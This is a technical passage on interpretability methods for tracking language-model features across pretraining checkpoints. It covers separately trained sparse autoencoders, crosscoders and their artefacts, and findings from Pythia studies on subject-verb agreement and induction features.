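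A feature that seems to vanish between checkpoints may survive as parts of several others. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features divide up a recurring structure differently each time an SAE is trained. A researcher can test for this by fitting the lost feature with a combination of a few features from the later SAE.

In the vision encoders, however, combinations helped much less. In the last row of the table, fitted combinations of features passed the output test for 1,852 pairs, compared with 1,790 for single matches. The tests have different standards, so a combination can capture much of a feature's influence without reproducing its effect to within 25%.

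Some disagreement also comes from the rule that decides which features fire. In a TopK SAE, a feature that scores just below the cut-off has an activation of zero, even though its counterpart in another SAE may score just above and fire. When Li limited each Pythia-70M graph to the features that fired, the reconstruction score for combinations fell from 0.85 to 0.47. Adding back only the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of that drop.

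The cut-off can lower the correlation between two features even when they respond almost identically. Before reporting such a feature as lost, the researcher can compare the two features' scores before the cut-off is applied.

### Counting only the drift above the noise floor

As with circuit searches, feature differences between two checkpoints are evidence that the model changed only if they exceed the differences between SAEs trained on the same checkpoint. Measuring this requires at least two SAEs with different random initializations at each checkpoint, and the same size, settings, training budget and matching rule throughout.

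If 42% of features match between two SAEs trained on the early checkpoint, and 40% match between two trained on the late one, then a 39% match rate between an early SAE and a late one is almost no evidence of change, even though most features have no match. The researcher needs the match rate between SAEs from the same checkpoint for both checkpoints, because that rate can change during training, as it probably did at layer 11.

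The noise accumulates along a chain of SAEs. If 42% of features matched at every step and each failure were independent, only $0.42^5$, or 1.3%, would last through five steps, even in a model that had stopped changing. More would last in practice, because a feature that one SAE recovers is more likely to turn up in the next, but Stecher and colleagues' method will still miss some features that the model kept. A broken lineage is therefore weak evidence that the model lost a feature, though a feature that reappears in four or more independent SAEs is unlikely to be an accident of training one of them.

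Before claiming that a model has lost a particular feature, a researcher can check how reliably separately trained SAEs recover it from the same checkpoint. Suppose an SAE has a 42% chance of recovering a feature. If the model still had that feature at the late checkpoint, two SAEs trained there would both miss it 34% of the time, and five would all miss it about 7% of the time. For a feature that SAEs recover 90% of the time, two would both miss it only 1% of the time. The researcher should therefore choose features that nearly every SAE recovers at the early checkpoint to look for at the late one.

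Decoder directions need an extra control, because comparing SAEs trained on the same checkpoint measures how much the SAEs disagree but not how much the activations rotate between checkpoints. Rotation alone may make the directions differ more between checkpoints than within one. If firing patterns differ no more between checkpoints than within one, rotation is a more likely explanation than a change in what the features detect.

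Using five random starts for each layer and checkpoint would raise the number of SAEs in Stecher and colleagues' study of Pythia-160M from 28 to 140. Training each on 256,000 tokens would be feasible, but SAEs trained so briefly are likely to differ a great deal from one another. If compute is limited, it is better used for longer training and several random starts at the two checkpoints that the claim is about.

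## How a crosscoder ties checkpoints together, and what it assumes

Comparing separately trained SAEs requires several training runs per checkpoint, and the researcher still has to match their features afterwards. A crosscoder avoids the matching step because it is one sparse autoencoder trained on several sets of activations together, so each feature has one index and one activation shared across all of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to compare the layers of one model and to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) adapted it to pretraining checkpoints.

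### One activation, several decoders

Suppose a researcher wants to compare an early checkpoint with a late one. She runs both on the same text and records one layer's activations at every token, $h^E$ for the early checkpoint and $h^L$ for the late one. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder adds the two encoders' outputs before applying ReLU:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e^E h^E + W_e^L h^L + b_e\right)$$

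Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activations from the shared list $z$:

$$\hat h^E = W_d^E z + b_d^E, \qquad \hat h^L = W_d^L z + b_d^L$$

Feature 17 therefore has one activation on each token but two decoder directions, $d_{17}^E$ and $d_{17}^L$. With ten checkpoints, there would be ten terms in the sum and ten decoders. Training minimises

$$\sum_t \|h^t - \hat h^t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_t \|d_i^t\|$$

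where $t$ runs over the checkpoints. The loss has the same two parts as an ordinary SAE's, with $\lambda$ setting the balance, but the penalty now weights each activation by the feature's decoder norms, added up over checkpoints. Without this weighting, training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders.

Adding the norms separately penalizes a short decoder more than taking the norm of both decoders as one long vector. Suppose a feature's late decoder has a norm of 3 and its early decoder has a norm of 0.3. Including the early decoder raises the separate sum from 3 to 3.3, but raises the single-vector norm only from 3 to about 3.015. The separate sum therefore pushes a short decoder to zero unless that decoder clearly improves the reconstruction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that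 the single-vector penalty doesn't produce features exclusive to one model.

### Reading absence from a decoder norm

If a feature's early decoder has a norm near zero, the feature adds almost nothing to the early checkpoint's reconstruction, however strongly it activates. Researchers take this to mean that the early checkpoint lacks the feature. They usually summarise the two norms in one number. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use the relative decoder norm:

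$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^L\|}{\|d_i^E\| + \|d_i^L\|}$$

A value of 0 means the feature writes only to the early checkpoint, 1 means only to the late one, and 0.5 means equally to both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a similar measure that divides by the larger norm:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^L\| - \|d_i^E\|}{\max(\|d_i^L\|, \|d_i^E\|)}\right)$$

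The two agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between, as these invented features show.

| Feature | Early norm | Late norm | $R$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Minder and colleagues call a feature exclusive if $\Delta$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 on the relative decoder norm. Feature B is exclusive to the late checkpoint by the first rule but not by the second. Under the first rule, a feature can count as absent from the early checkpoint even if its early decoder is up to a fifth as long as its late one, so anyone claiming that a feature is absent should report both norms.

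The norms are comparable only if the two checkpoints' activations are about the same size. If training doubled every activation and changed nothing else, each shared feature would need a late decoder twice as long as its early one, and $R$ would be 0.67. Minder and colleagues saw this kind of shift between a base model and its chat version. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations before training a crosscoder across layers, and the same step makes sense for checkpoints.

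A long decoder vector doesn't show that the model still uses the feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a feature can deteriorate during further training. It can fade, and only this shortens the decoder vector. It can also rotate towards other features and become harder to distinguish from them, or stay clear while later layers fail to adapt and read it wrongly.

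### Sameness by construction

A researcher who matches features from two SAEs can reject the match if their activations turn out to be uncorrelated. A crosscoder doesn't allow this test, because its architecture gives each feature a single activation for both checkpoints. Feature 17's early and late firing patterns therefore agree perfectly whatever the checkpoints contain, so their agreement isn't evidence that the two checkpoints share the feature.

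The loss doesn't require a feature's two decoder directions to be similar. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it activates on the same inputs, even if its direction drifts. Like matching by firing, this suits checkpoints, but it means that "shared" describes when a feature fires, not what it does to the model's output.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned decoder directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way in these cases, but they did not investigate.

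There is a good defence of the shared activation, which is that it has to be useful at both checkpoints. Take one feature, hold its activations fixed, and leave aside the penalty and all other features. If $h^E$ is measured from its average, the early decoder that gives the best reconstruction is

$$d^E = \frac{\sum_x z(x)\, h^E(x)}{\sum_x z(x)^2}$$

where $x$ runs over tokens. If nothing in the early activations varies with $z$, the terms in the numerator cancel and $d^E$ is close to zero. A long early decoder is therefore evidence that the early activations contain something that regularly accompanies the feature's firing.

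A feature can have a substantial decoder norm at a checkpoint that doesn't represent what the feature's label describes. Suppose the late checkpoint represents French surnames, while the early one represents only whether a word is capitalised. The encoder receives both checkpoints' activations, so the feature can use the late ones to fire on French surnames alone. All of these words are capitalised, so the early decoder can improve its reconstruction by writing the direction for capitalised words. The feature then has a substantial norm at both checkpoints and is labelled "French surnames", although the early checkpoint doesn't distinguish French surnames from other capitalised words. A separate feature for capitalised words would remove most of this effect, but the dictionary may not have room for one.

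A similar mismatch occurs in crosscoders trained across the layers of a transformer. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) found that decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, which suggests that the features are present throughout the model. Yet on average only one or two layers effectively drove each feature's activation. The same may be true of checkpoints, in which case a graph of decoder norms over training would make features seem to form earlier than they did.

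One remedy is to restrict the encoder's input. Lindsey and colleagues tried a version in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. Applied to checkpoints, this would prevent the crosscoder from using a late checkpoint's activations to reconstruct an early one's. In their experiments, however, the restricted version only did as well as an ordinary crosscoder whose dictionary was a third or a quarter of the size.

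### Shared features that look exclusive

A crosscoder can also make a feature look absent from a checkpoint that has it. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty, the second term of the loss above, causes this error.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $m$ to a checkpoint's activations whenever it occurs, and a feature that fires on exactly those tokens contributes a vector of length $c$ in the same direction. On each such token, the crosscoder's loss for that checkpoint is

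$$(m - c)^2 + \lambda c$$

This expression is lowest at $c = m - \lambda/2$, or at $c = 0$ if $m$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept of length 3 at the late checkpoint gets a contribution of 2.5, while the same concept with a length of 0.4 at the early checkpoint gets a contribution of 0. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, even though the early checkpoint contains the concept.

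Features that are still forming are likely to be weak, so complete shrinkage would tend to make them seem to appear later than they do. It would also make a gradual start look sudden, because the decoder norm stays at zero until the concept passes the threshold.

The second error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder divides one concept between two features. Suppose both checkpoints represent a concept on the same tokens. A single shared feature with activation $z$ costs

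$$\lambda z\left(\|d^E\| + \|d^L\|\right)$$

Alternatively, one feature could have the early decoder direction and a late decoder of zero, while another had the late direction and an early decoder of zero. If both fire with activation $z$, they cost

$$\lambda z\left(\|d^E\| + 0\right) + \lambda z\left(0 + \|d^L\|\right)$$

The L1 penalty and the reconstruction are the same in both cases, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared feature over the pair. If training produces the pair, a researcher would report that one feature disappeared and another replaced it, even though the model represented the same concept throughout.

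The error can also be partial. Suppose a concept covers French and German surnames at the early checkpoint and French and Italian surnames at the late one. An ideal crosscoder would have a shared feature for the French names, an early feature for the German ones and a late feature for the Italian ones. But the L1 penalty is the same for a solution with only two features, an early one for French and German names and a late one for French and Italian names. That solution doesn't show that the French names are common to both checkpoints.

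Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which one feature was exclusive to the base model, the other was exclusive to the chat model, and the cosine similarity between their decoder directions was above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, which may reflect a real change in when the models use a concept. In other pairs, the two features fired together much of the time.

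### What BatchTopK changes

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder norms. It multiplies each activation by the feature's summed decoder norms, ranks the results across a batch of tokens, and keeps only enough of the largest to average $k$ per token. Without this penalty, the decoder norm of a weak early concept doesn't directly increase the loss, so there is less pressure towards complete shrinkage.

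The limit on active features also breaks the tie that allows decoupling, because a shared feature takes up one of the $k$ places when it fires, while a pair of exclusive features takes up two. In the surname example, a French name activates one feature in the ideal solution and two in the alternative. But the ideal solution needs three dictionary features instead of two, so a small dictionary could still favour the alternative.

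To find out how many exclusive features were false, Minder and colleagues measured how well each one explains the activations of the model that supposedly lacks it. In the notation used here, they scale the late direction to fit the early activations as closely as possible:

$$\beta^E = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\|\beta\, z(x)\, d^L - h^E(x)\right\|^2$$

They compute $\beta^L$ in the same way from the late activations and take the ratio $\beta^E/\beta^L$. A ratio near 0 suggests that only the late model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it. The table gives the number of features with $\Delta$ of at least 0.9 and the share of them that Minder and colleagues count as false because their ratio is above 0.6.

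| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

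In every comparison, about half or more of the features that appeared exclusive to one model in the L1 crosscoders were not. Lindsey and colleagues had found that their crosscoder's decoder norms fell into three clear groups, which they interpreted as base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only features. Minder and colleagues argue that the loss produces much of this separation.

The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK, because it found no exclusive features there and so couldn't have found false ones. In the medical comparison, 13 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's features had a ratio below 0.2, so the model had probably gained some features that the norm cut-off missed.

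BatchTopK crosscoders also leave much of the difference between models unexplained. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's and measured how far the predictions moved from the chat model's original ones. Adding back what the crosscoder's features contribute to the chat model closed 59% of this gap. Adding back instead the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A crosscoder that shows no change between two checkpoints is therefore only weak evidence that nothing changed.

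### Unrelated features that look shared

The opposite error is to give different things the same feature number. In a small dictionary, the loss favours shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also improves two reconstructions. If the improvement outweighs the penalty, sharing doubles the feature's net benefit, so shared features fill most of the dictionary.

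BatchTopK has the same bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models, for a total of 1.2, over one that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. They tried choosing the active features separately for each model, which removes the bias. This produced more features that appeared exclusive to one model, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of genuinely exclusive features did not rise.

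Competition for space also changes the exclusive features that remain. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in firing rates using a dictionary of 1,024 features on artificial data with 700 known features. The difference disappeared when they used a dictionary of 4,096 features on data with only 450.

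To address this, they designate some features as shared in advance. These features have the same decoder direction in both models and a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they can capture much of what the models have in common. With about 10,000 shared features out of 250,000, the exclusive features fired less often and became easier to interpret. Shared features are poorly suited to distant checkpoints, though, because a single decoder direction can't represent a feature whose direction has rotated during training.

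Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve some dictionary features for each model and fix those features' decoders at zero for the other model. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. All the crosscoders they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. Crosscoders with reserved features recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, particularly when the dictionary was small, but usually produced more false positives.

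The researcher decides in advance how many features to reserve as exclusive, so their number doesn't measure how much the model changed. The method also becomes unwieldy for a series of checkpoints. With ten checkpoints, a feature could be present in any of 1,023 combinations, or 55 if every feature is present for one unbroken period.

The evidence of over-sharing in real models comes from pairs of very different models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) separately trained two five-layer language models, one mixture-of-experts and one dense. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their two decoder directions had a cosine near zero. Designating some features as shared helped only when the penalty on them was about 0.7 times the usual one; penalties of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one did not help. Even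 at 0.7, the other shared features stayed poorly aligned, and some had exactly opposite decoder directions in the two models.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. Low cosines alone don't establish this, because separately trained models have unrelated internal coordinates. Within one training run, a low cosine between neighbouring checkpoints would be stronger evidence of overestimation, but between distant checkpoints it would again be ambiguous.

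Block crosscoders replace each single direction with a block of several. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026), the test data had 64 features shared by two simulated models and 32 exclusive to each. The crosscoder often put a feature from one model and an unrelated feature from the other into the same block. Reserving blocks for each model made this much rarer.

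Jerpelea and Ananthram say that the problem is specific to blocks. An ordinary feature has only one activation, so two concepts could share it without loss only if they always fired together and equally strongly. But when the dictionary is too small, an imperfect merger may still be the best use of a feature. Suppose the early checkpoint has a concept that fires on 100 tokens, and the late one has an unrelated concept of the same strength that fires on 50 of those tokens and 50 others. A feature that fires on all 150 tokens can remove two thirds of the squared error from each concept, for a total of 1.33 concepts' worth. A feature that fires only for the early concept can remove all of that concept's error and a quarter of the other's, for a total of 1.25. The merged feature removes more error, but it also fires more often, so a strong sparsity penalty could reverse the result.

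These tests used base and fine-tuned models, separately trained models, layers of one model, or artificial data. None compared two checkpoints from a pretraining run. Masip and colleagues came closest when they used crosscoders to follow features through an image model as it learned a sequence of tasks. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, so the error rates in the table above may not apply to pretraining checkpoints.

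### Checks for a crosscoder on checkpoints

The most direct way to check whether a feature is shared is to encode each checkpoint separately. The researcher computes $W_e^E h^E$ and $W_e^L h^L$ for the feature on new text and measures how well each predicts the feature's full activation. She should use the values from before the bias and ReLU, because applying these to each checkpoint separately can hide its contribution. For example, if each checkpoint contributes 1.5 and the bias is −2, the feature's full activation is 1, but either checkpoint alone would give zero.

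If the early contribution predicts nothing, the encoder is relying on the late checkpoint. The early checkpoint may still contain the information, because the encoder may not have used a redundant copy. To find out, she can train a new encoder on the early activations alone to predict the feature's activation. She also needs a baseline from the untrained model, since some features follow so closely from the words themselves that an encoder could predict them from that model's activations.

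For a feature that looks exclusive, Minder and colleagues split their ratio in two. The reconstruction ratio applies the same fit to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the early activations, and a high value means that other features already supply the concept (decoupling). The error ratio applies the fit to what remains of the early activations after subtracting every other feature's contribution, and a high value points to complete shrinkage. They accept a feature as exclusive if the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and the error ratio is below 0.2.

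These ratios can mislead in pretraining because they are computed by testing for the late direction in the early activations. If the early checkpoint represents the concept in a direction at right angles to the late one, both ratios will be near zero and the feature will wrongly appear to be new. This is a real risk, because Stecher and colleagues' early decoder directions bore little resemblance to the final ones. The researcher can instead fit a free direction with the formula for $d^E$ given earlier, then check on new text whether it reconstructs the early activations better than a direction fitted to shuffled activations of the feature. Even then, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to fire in different places, as Minder and colleagues caution.

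A researcher can test a crosscoder by planting a feature at only one checkpoint. She adds a random direction to the late checkpoint's activations after every comma, but not to the early checkpoint's. She then trains the crosscoder on the altered data and finds the feature whose late decoder matches the planted direction. Its relative decoder norm should be 1. If it is 0.7, the early decoder has learned something the early checkpoint normally represents after commas, and other features with a value of 0.7 may also be absent from the early checkpoint. To measure shrinkage, she can then plant the direction at both checkpoints and weaken the early copy until the crosscoder no longer detects it.

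An even simpler test is to give the crosscoder the same checkpoint twice. Every feature should then be shared, so any that looks exclusive to one copy is an artefact.

Finally, the researcher should retrain the crosscoder with new seeds. Training one dictionary on all the checkpoints removes disagreements between separate SAEs, but a crosscoder trained with another seed could still divide the same activations into different features. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block-based dictionaries on artificial data, changing only the seed. Every known feature had its own block in at least one dictionary, but some features were split or missing in others. A feature in a checkpoint crosscoder should recur across seeds with about the same relative decoder norm. If it is exclusive to the late checkpoint in one crosscoder but shared between checkpoints in another, the first result is not good evidence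 that the feature appeared during training.

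## What crosscoders found in pretraining runs

Two 2025 studies trained crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints. One trained a single dictionary on 32 checkpoints from one run. The other compared two or three checkpoints at a time and measured which features affected performance on a grammatical task. Both report features that last through much of training. A crosscoder gives a feature the same index at every checkpoint by design, so these findings need support from other measurements.

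### Thirty-two checkpoints in one dictionary

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Xuyang Ge and colleagues studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. They recorded the output of one middle layer (layer 6 in the smaller model, layer 16 in the larger) on 800 million tokens of text. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768.

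The crosscoders used a penalty that levels off instead of the L1 penalty, so a strong activation is penalized little more than a moderate one. A feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation multiplied by its decoder norm there passes a learned threshold. As a side effect, features absent from a checkpoint keep a short decoder vector there instead of one with zero length. The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as separately trained SAEs.

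Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were present in the untrained model and typically responded to one particular token. This is possible without any learning because every token starts with its own random vector. The decoder norms of these features dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. Emergent features started to form at about step 1,000 and peaked at various later times.

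In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token mostly emerged between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Estimates of when a mechanism emerges can therefore depend on whether researchers look for heads or features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features rated for complexity by a language model.

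All of these dates rely on decoder norms, so Ge and colleagues checked the norms with linear probes. For each feature in a 6,144-feature crosscoder, they trained a probe at each checkpoint to predict when the feature was active, using only that checkpoint's activations. Probe error tended to be high where the decoder norm was low, with a mean correlation of −0.867 across features (standard deviation 0.153).

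This result makes it unlikely that shrinkage alone produced the rise in decoder norms, because the probes should have detected a concept that was present but weak. It doesn't rule out proxies, because a probe for French surnames can rely on capitalisation just as a crosscoder's decoder can. The check also used the smallest dictionary, while most of the findings for Pythia-160M come from a dictionary 16 times as large.

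### How long a feature lasts

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. Most emergent features in Pythia-160M had lifetimes of more than 60% of the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that models robustly retain what they learn.

The spacing of the checkpoints affects this measure. Of the 32 checkpoints, 21 are at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that emerges at step 1,000 and lasts to the end has a lifetime of 21/32, or 66%. A lifetime above 60% is therefore close to the maximum for an emergent feature, which supports the claim that these features persist. But a feature that lasts from step 14,000 to the end has a lifetime of only 12/32, or 38%, although it exists for 90% of the run. A feature that lasts from step 1,000 to step 9,000 has a lifetime of 28%, although it exists for less than 6% of the run.

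The measure also ignores order, so a feature that disappears for five checkpoints and returns has the same lifetime as one that forms five checkpoints later and stays. Researchers who want to claim that a feature persists should report its longest unbroken period, in training steps.

### The change of direction near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder directions across checkpoints. They report that for most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. Later changes were more gradual, and the final direction still resembled the one just after step 1,000. In the crosscoder, the directions before and after the change nevertheless belong to the same feature.

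The averages that Ge and colleagues plot are for emergent features in Pythia-160M, whose decoder norms are close to zero before step 1,000. The direction of such a short vector may be mostly noise, and two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The simplest interpretation is that these features did not exist before about step 1,000, so there is no earlier feature to match them with.

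Initialisation features are harder to judge because they can have long decoder vectors both before and after the change. For example, a feature might fire on the word "vocal" at steps 512 and 2,000 but have perpendicular decoder vectors at those steps. It would count as the same feature if judged by what it fires on, but as two unrelated features if judged by direction.

A shared rotation of the activations would justify counting one feature. If training turned the whole residual stream, every feature's direction would change, but the angles between features would stay the same. To test for this, a researcher can look for the single rotation $R$ that best carries the early directions onto the late ones:

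$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \sum_i \left\| R\,\hat d_i^{\,512} - \hat d_i^{\,2000} \right\|^2$$

where $\hat d_i$ is a decoder direction scaled to length 1. She should fit $R$ on several thousand features and test it on others. With only a few hundred, a rotation in 768 dimensions could line up almost any two sets of nearly perpendicular directions. If the held-out features also line up, the model's coordinates changed and the features kept their places relative to one another.

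The feature should also have a similar effect on the output at both checkpoints, after accounting for the rotation. If each feature needed its own rotation, or if the early direction had no effect on the output, the only evidence for a single feature would be that it fires on the same inputs at both checkpoints. That evidence is weak for a feature that responds to a single token, because both checkpoints receive the token as input and could each represent it without the later representation having developed from the earlier one.

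One experiment counts against a complete rotation, at least in the last layer. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 using the unembedding matrix from step 1,000. This matrix turns the last layer's output into logits. The loss was 1.50 nats lower than with the step-256 matrix. If training had rotated the hidden states into unrelated directions between those steps, the later matrix should have decoded the earlier states poorly. The evidence is indirect, because the gain may come from a few directions that encode word frequency, and Ge and colleagues measured a middle layer of a different model.

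The model does change around this time. In three Pythia models, He and colleagues found that the unembedding matrices reorganise most between steps 512 and about 1,600. The learning-rate warm-up ends within this period, at step 1,430. Before the change, Ge and colleagues found, the models mainly learn how often words and pairs of words occur. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart in this period for either study to show whether the directions turned gradually or all at once.

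### Features that lead in turn

Ge and colleagues also followed the features behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's contribution at each checkpoint by attribution patching. Without the averaging over several gradients, the contribution of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$ is

$$\big[z_i(x) - z_i(x')\big]\ \left(d_i^t \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h^t}\right)$$

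where $x$ is the sentence, $x'$ is its partner with the other grammatical number, and $m$ measures the model's preference for the right verb. The first factor is the same at every checkpoint, except where the threshold switches the feature off, because a crosscoder feature has only one activation. So if the contribution changes, either the decoder vector has changed or later layers respond to it differently.

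The first features to contribute were 18341, for plural nouns, and 47045, for plural subjects. Features 68813, 50159 and 69636 then each became the largest contributor, in that order. Feature 68813 marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk". Features 50159 and 69636 both respond to the end of such a phrase, 69636 more accurately.

Feature 68813 can persist in the model after another feature overtakes it. If its decoder norm stays high, the feature is still present even as its contribution to agreement falls, as head (15,7)'s did in Pythia-1b. Decoder norm is therefore relevant evidence of whether a single feature persists, but showing that the circuit's leading parts have changed requires ranking many units by their contributions.

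Features 50159 and 69636 have nearly the same description, so there are two possible explanations for the change between them. Training may have replaced a rough detector with a better one (a handover), or the model may have refined a single detector and the crosscoder gave the later version a new number.

Ge and colleagues found a clear case of the second explanation. Features 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long passages of repeated text, and each exists only during its own continuous stretch of training. Ge and colleagues then searched crosscoders of different sizes for features with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to this group. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, but the total number of these features rose with dictionary size.

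| Features in the crosscoder | Successive features for repeated text |
|---|---|
| 6,144 | 3 |
| 12,288 | 4 |
| 24,576 | 6 |
| 49,152 | 7 |
| 98,304 | 8 |

The checkpoints were the same each time, so the counts of two and seven detector changes cannot both be right. Ge and colleagues suggest that the detector's firing pattern shifted slightly during training and that larger dictionaries could represent more of the shifts. Three of the eight detector features in the largest dictionary are among the ten features that contribute most to the induction task. A researcher who used that dictionary to study induction could therefore mistake one gradually changing detector for several that replaced one another.

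For features 50159 and 69636, she could compare the decoder directions and firing at the checkpoints where one feature gives way to the other. Nearly parallel directions and similar firing would suggest that both features represent the same detector. Two long decoder vectors in clearly different directions at the same checkpoint would suggest that one detector replaced another. If a smaller dictionary merged the two features, that would also suggest a single detector.

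### Relative indirect effect

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) began with a task and looked for the features that affected performance on it. They used Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, and chose checkpoints around jumps in accuracy or changes in the middle layer's activations. For each pair or triplet of checkpoints, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens from the model's own training data. Their stated loss includes the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive.

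To measure a feature's importance, they asked how much removing it would change the model's preference between a right and a wrong verb. With $m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$, the indirect effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is

$$\text{IE}_i^c = m(\text{feature } i \text{ set to zero}) - m(\text{unchanged})$$

A positive value means that the feature supports the right answer. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, and then divided each by the total over the three checkpoints to get the relative indirect effect (RelIE):

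$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}| + |\text{IE}_i^{c_2}| + |\text{IE}_i^{c_3}|}$$

Absolute effects of 0.260, 0.006 and 0.230, for instance, give shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46.

The shares omit the size and sign of the effects. Effects a tenth as large would give the same three shares, so the effects themselves have to accompany them. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that harmed the answer at one checkpoint and helped at another would appear to do the same thing at both.

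For Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. These figures seem to assume 2 million tokens per step, so the checkpoints would be steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000 (the end of training). At the first checkpoint, the important features mostly responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans" or "-ists". At later checkpoints, they responded to broader classes, such as plural nouns for people, prepositions, and nouns formed from verbs.

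Many of the features with the largest effects were shared between the second and third checkpoints. Others were important at only one of the two, although accuracy hardly changed between them.

### Three explanations for feature 3852

Feature 3852 responds to the word fragment "man". Its shares of the indirect effect in Pythia-1B are 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. Few features drop and recover in this way, and those that do are usually hard to interpret and often fire on random tokens, punctuation or line breaks.

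Three explanations fit the numbers. The model may have lost the feature by 4 billion tokens and regained it later. It may have kept the feature throughout but not used it for agreement at the middle checkpoint. Or the early and late models may contain different patterns that the crosscoder treated as one feature. This last explanation is possible because the feature usually fires on the noun "man" but also fires on the first part of "manned aircraft". An early detector for the letters and a late detector for the noun would often fire together, so the crosscoder could represent both with one feature.

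To separate these histories, a researcher can train one probe per checkpoint to predict the feature from that checkpoint's activations alone, then record which tokens each probe gets right on new text.

| History | Probe at 4 billion tokens | Probes at 1 and 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and regained | Fails | Succeed on the same tokens |
| Present but unused | Succeeds | Succeed on the same tokens |
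| Two patterns joined | Either | Succeed on different tokens |

For feature 3852, the test should use only passages that contain the token "man", some with the noun and some with a word like "manned". Even an untrained checkpoint can probably distinguish this token from others, so all three probes would do well on ordinary text. The test should also include a probe on the untrained model as a baseline.

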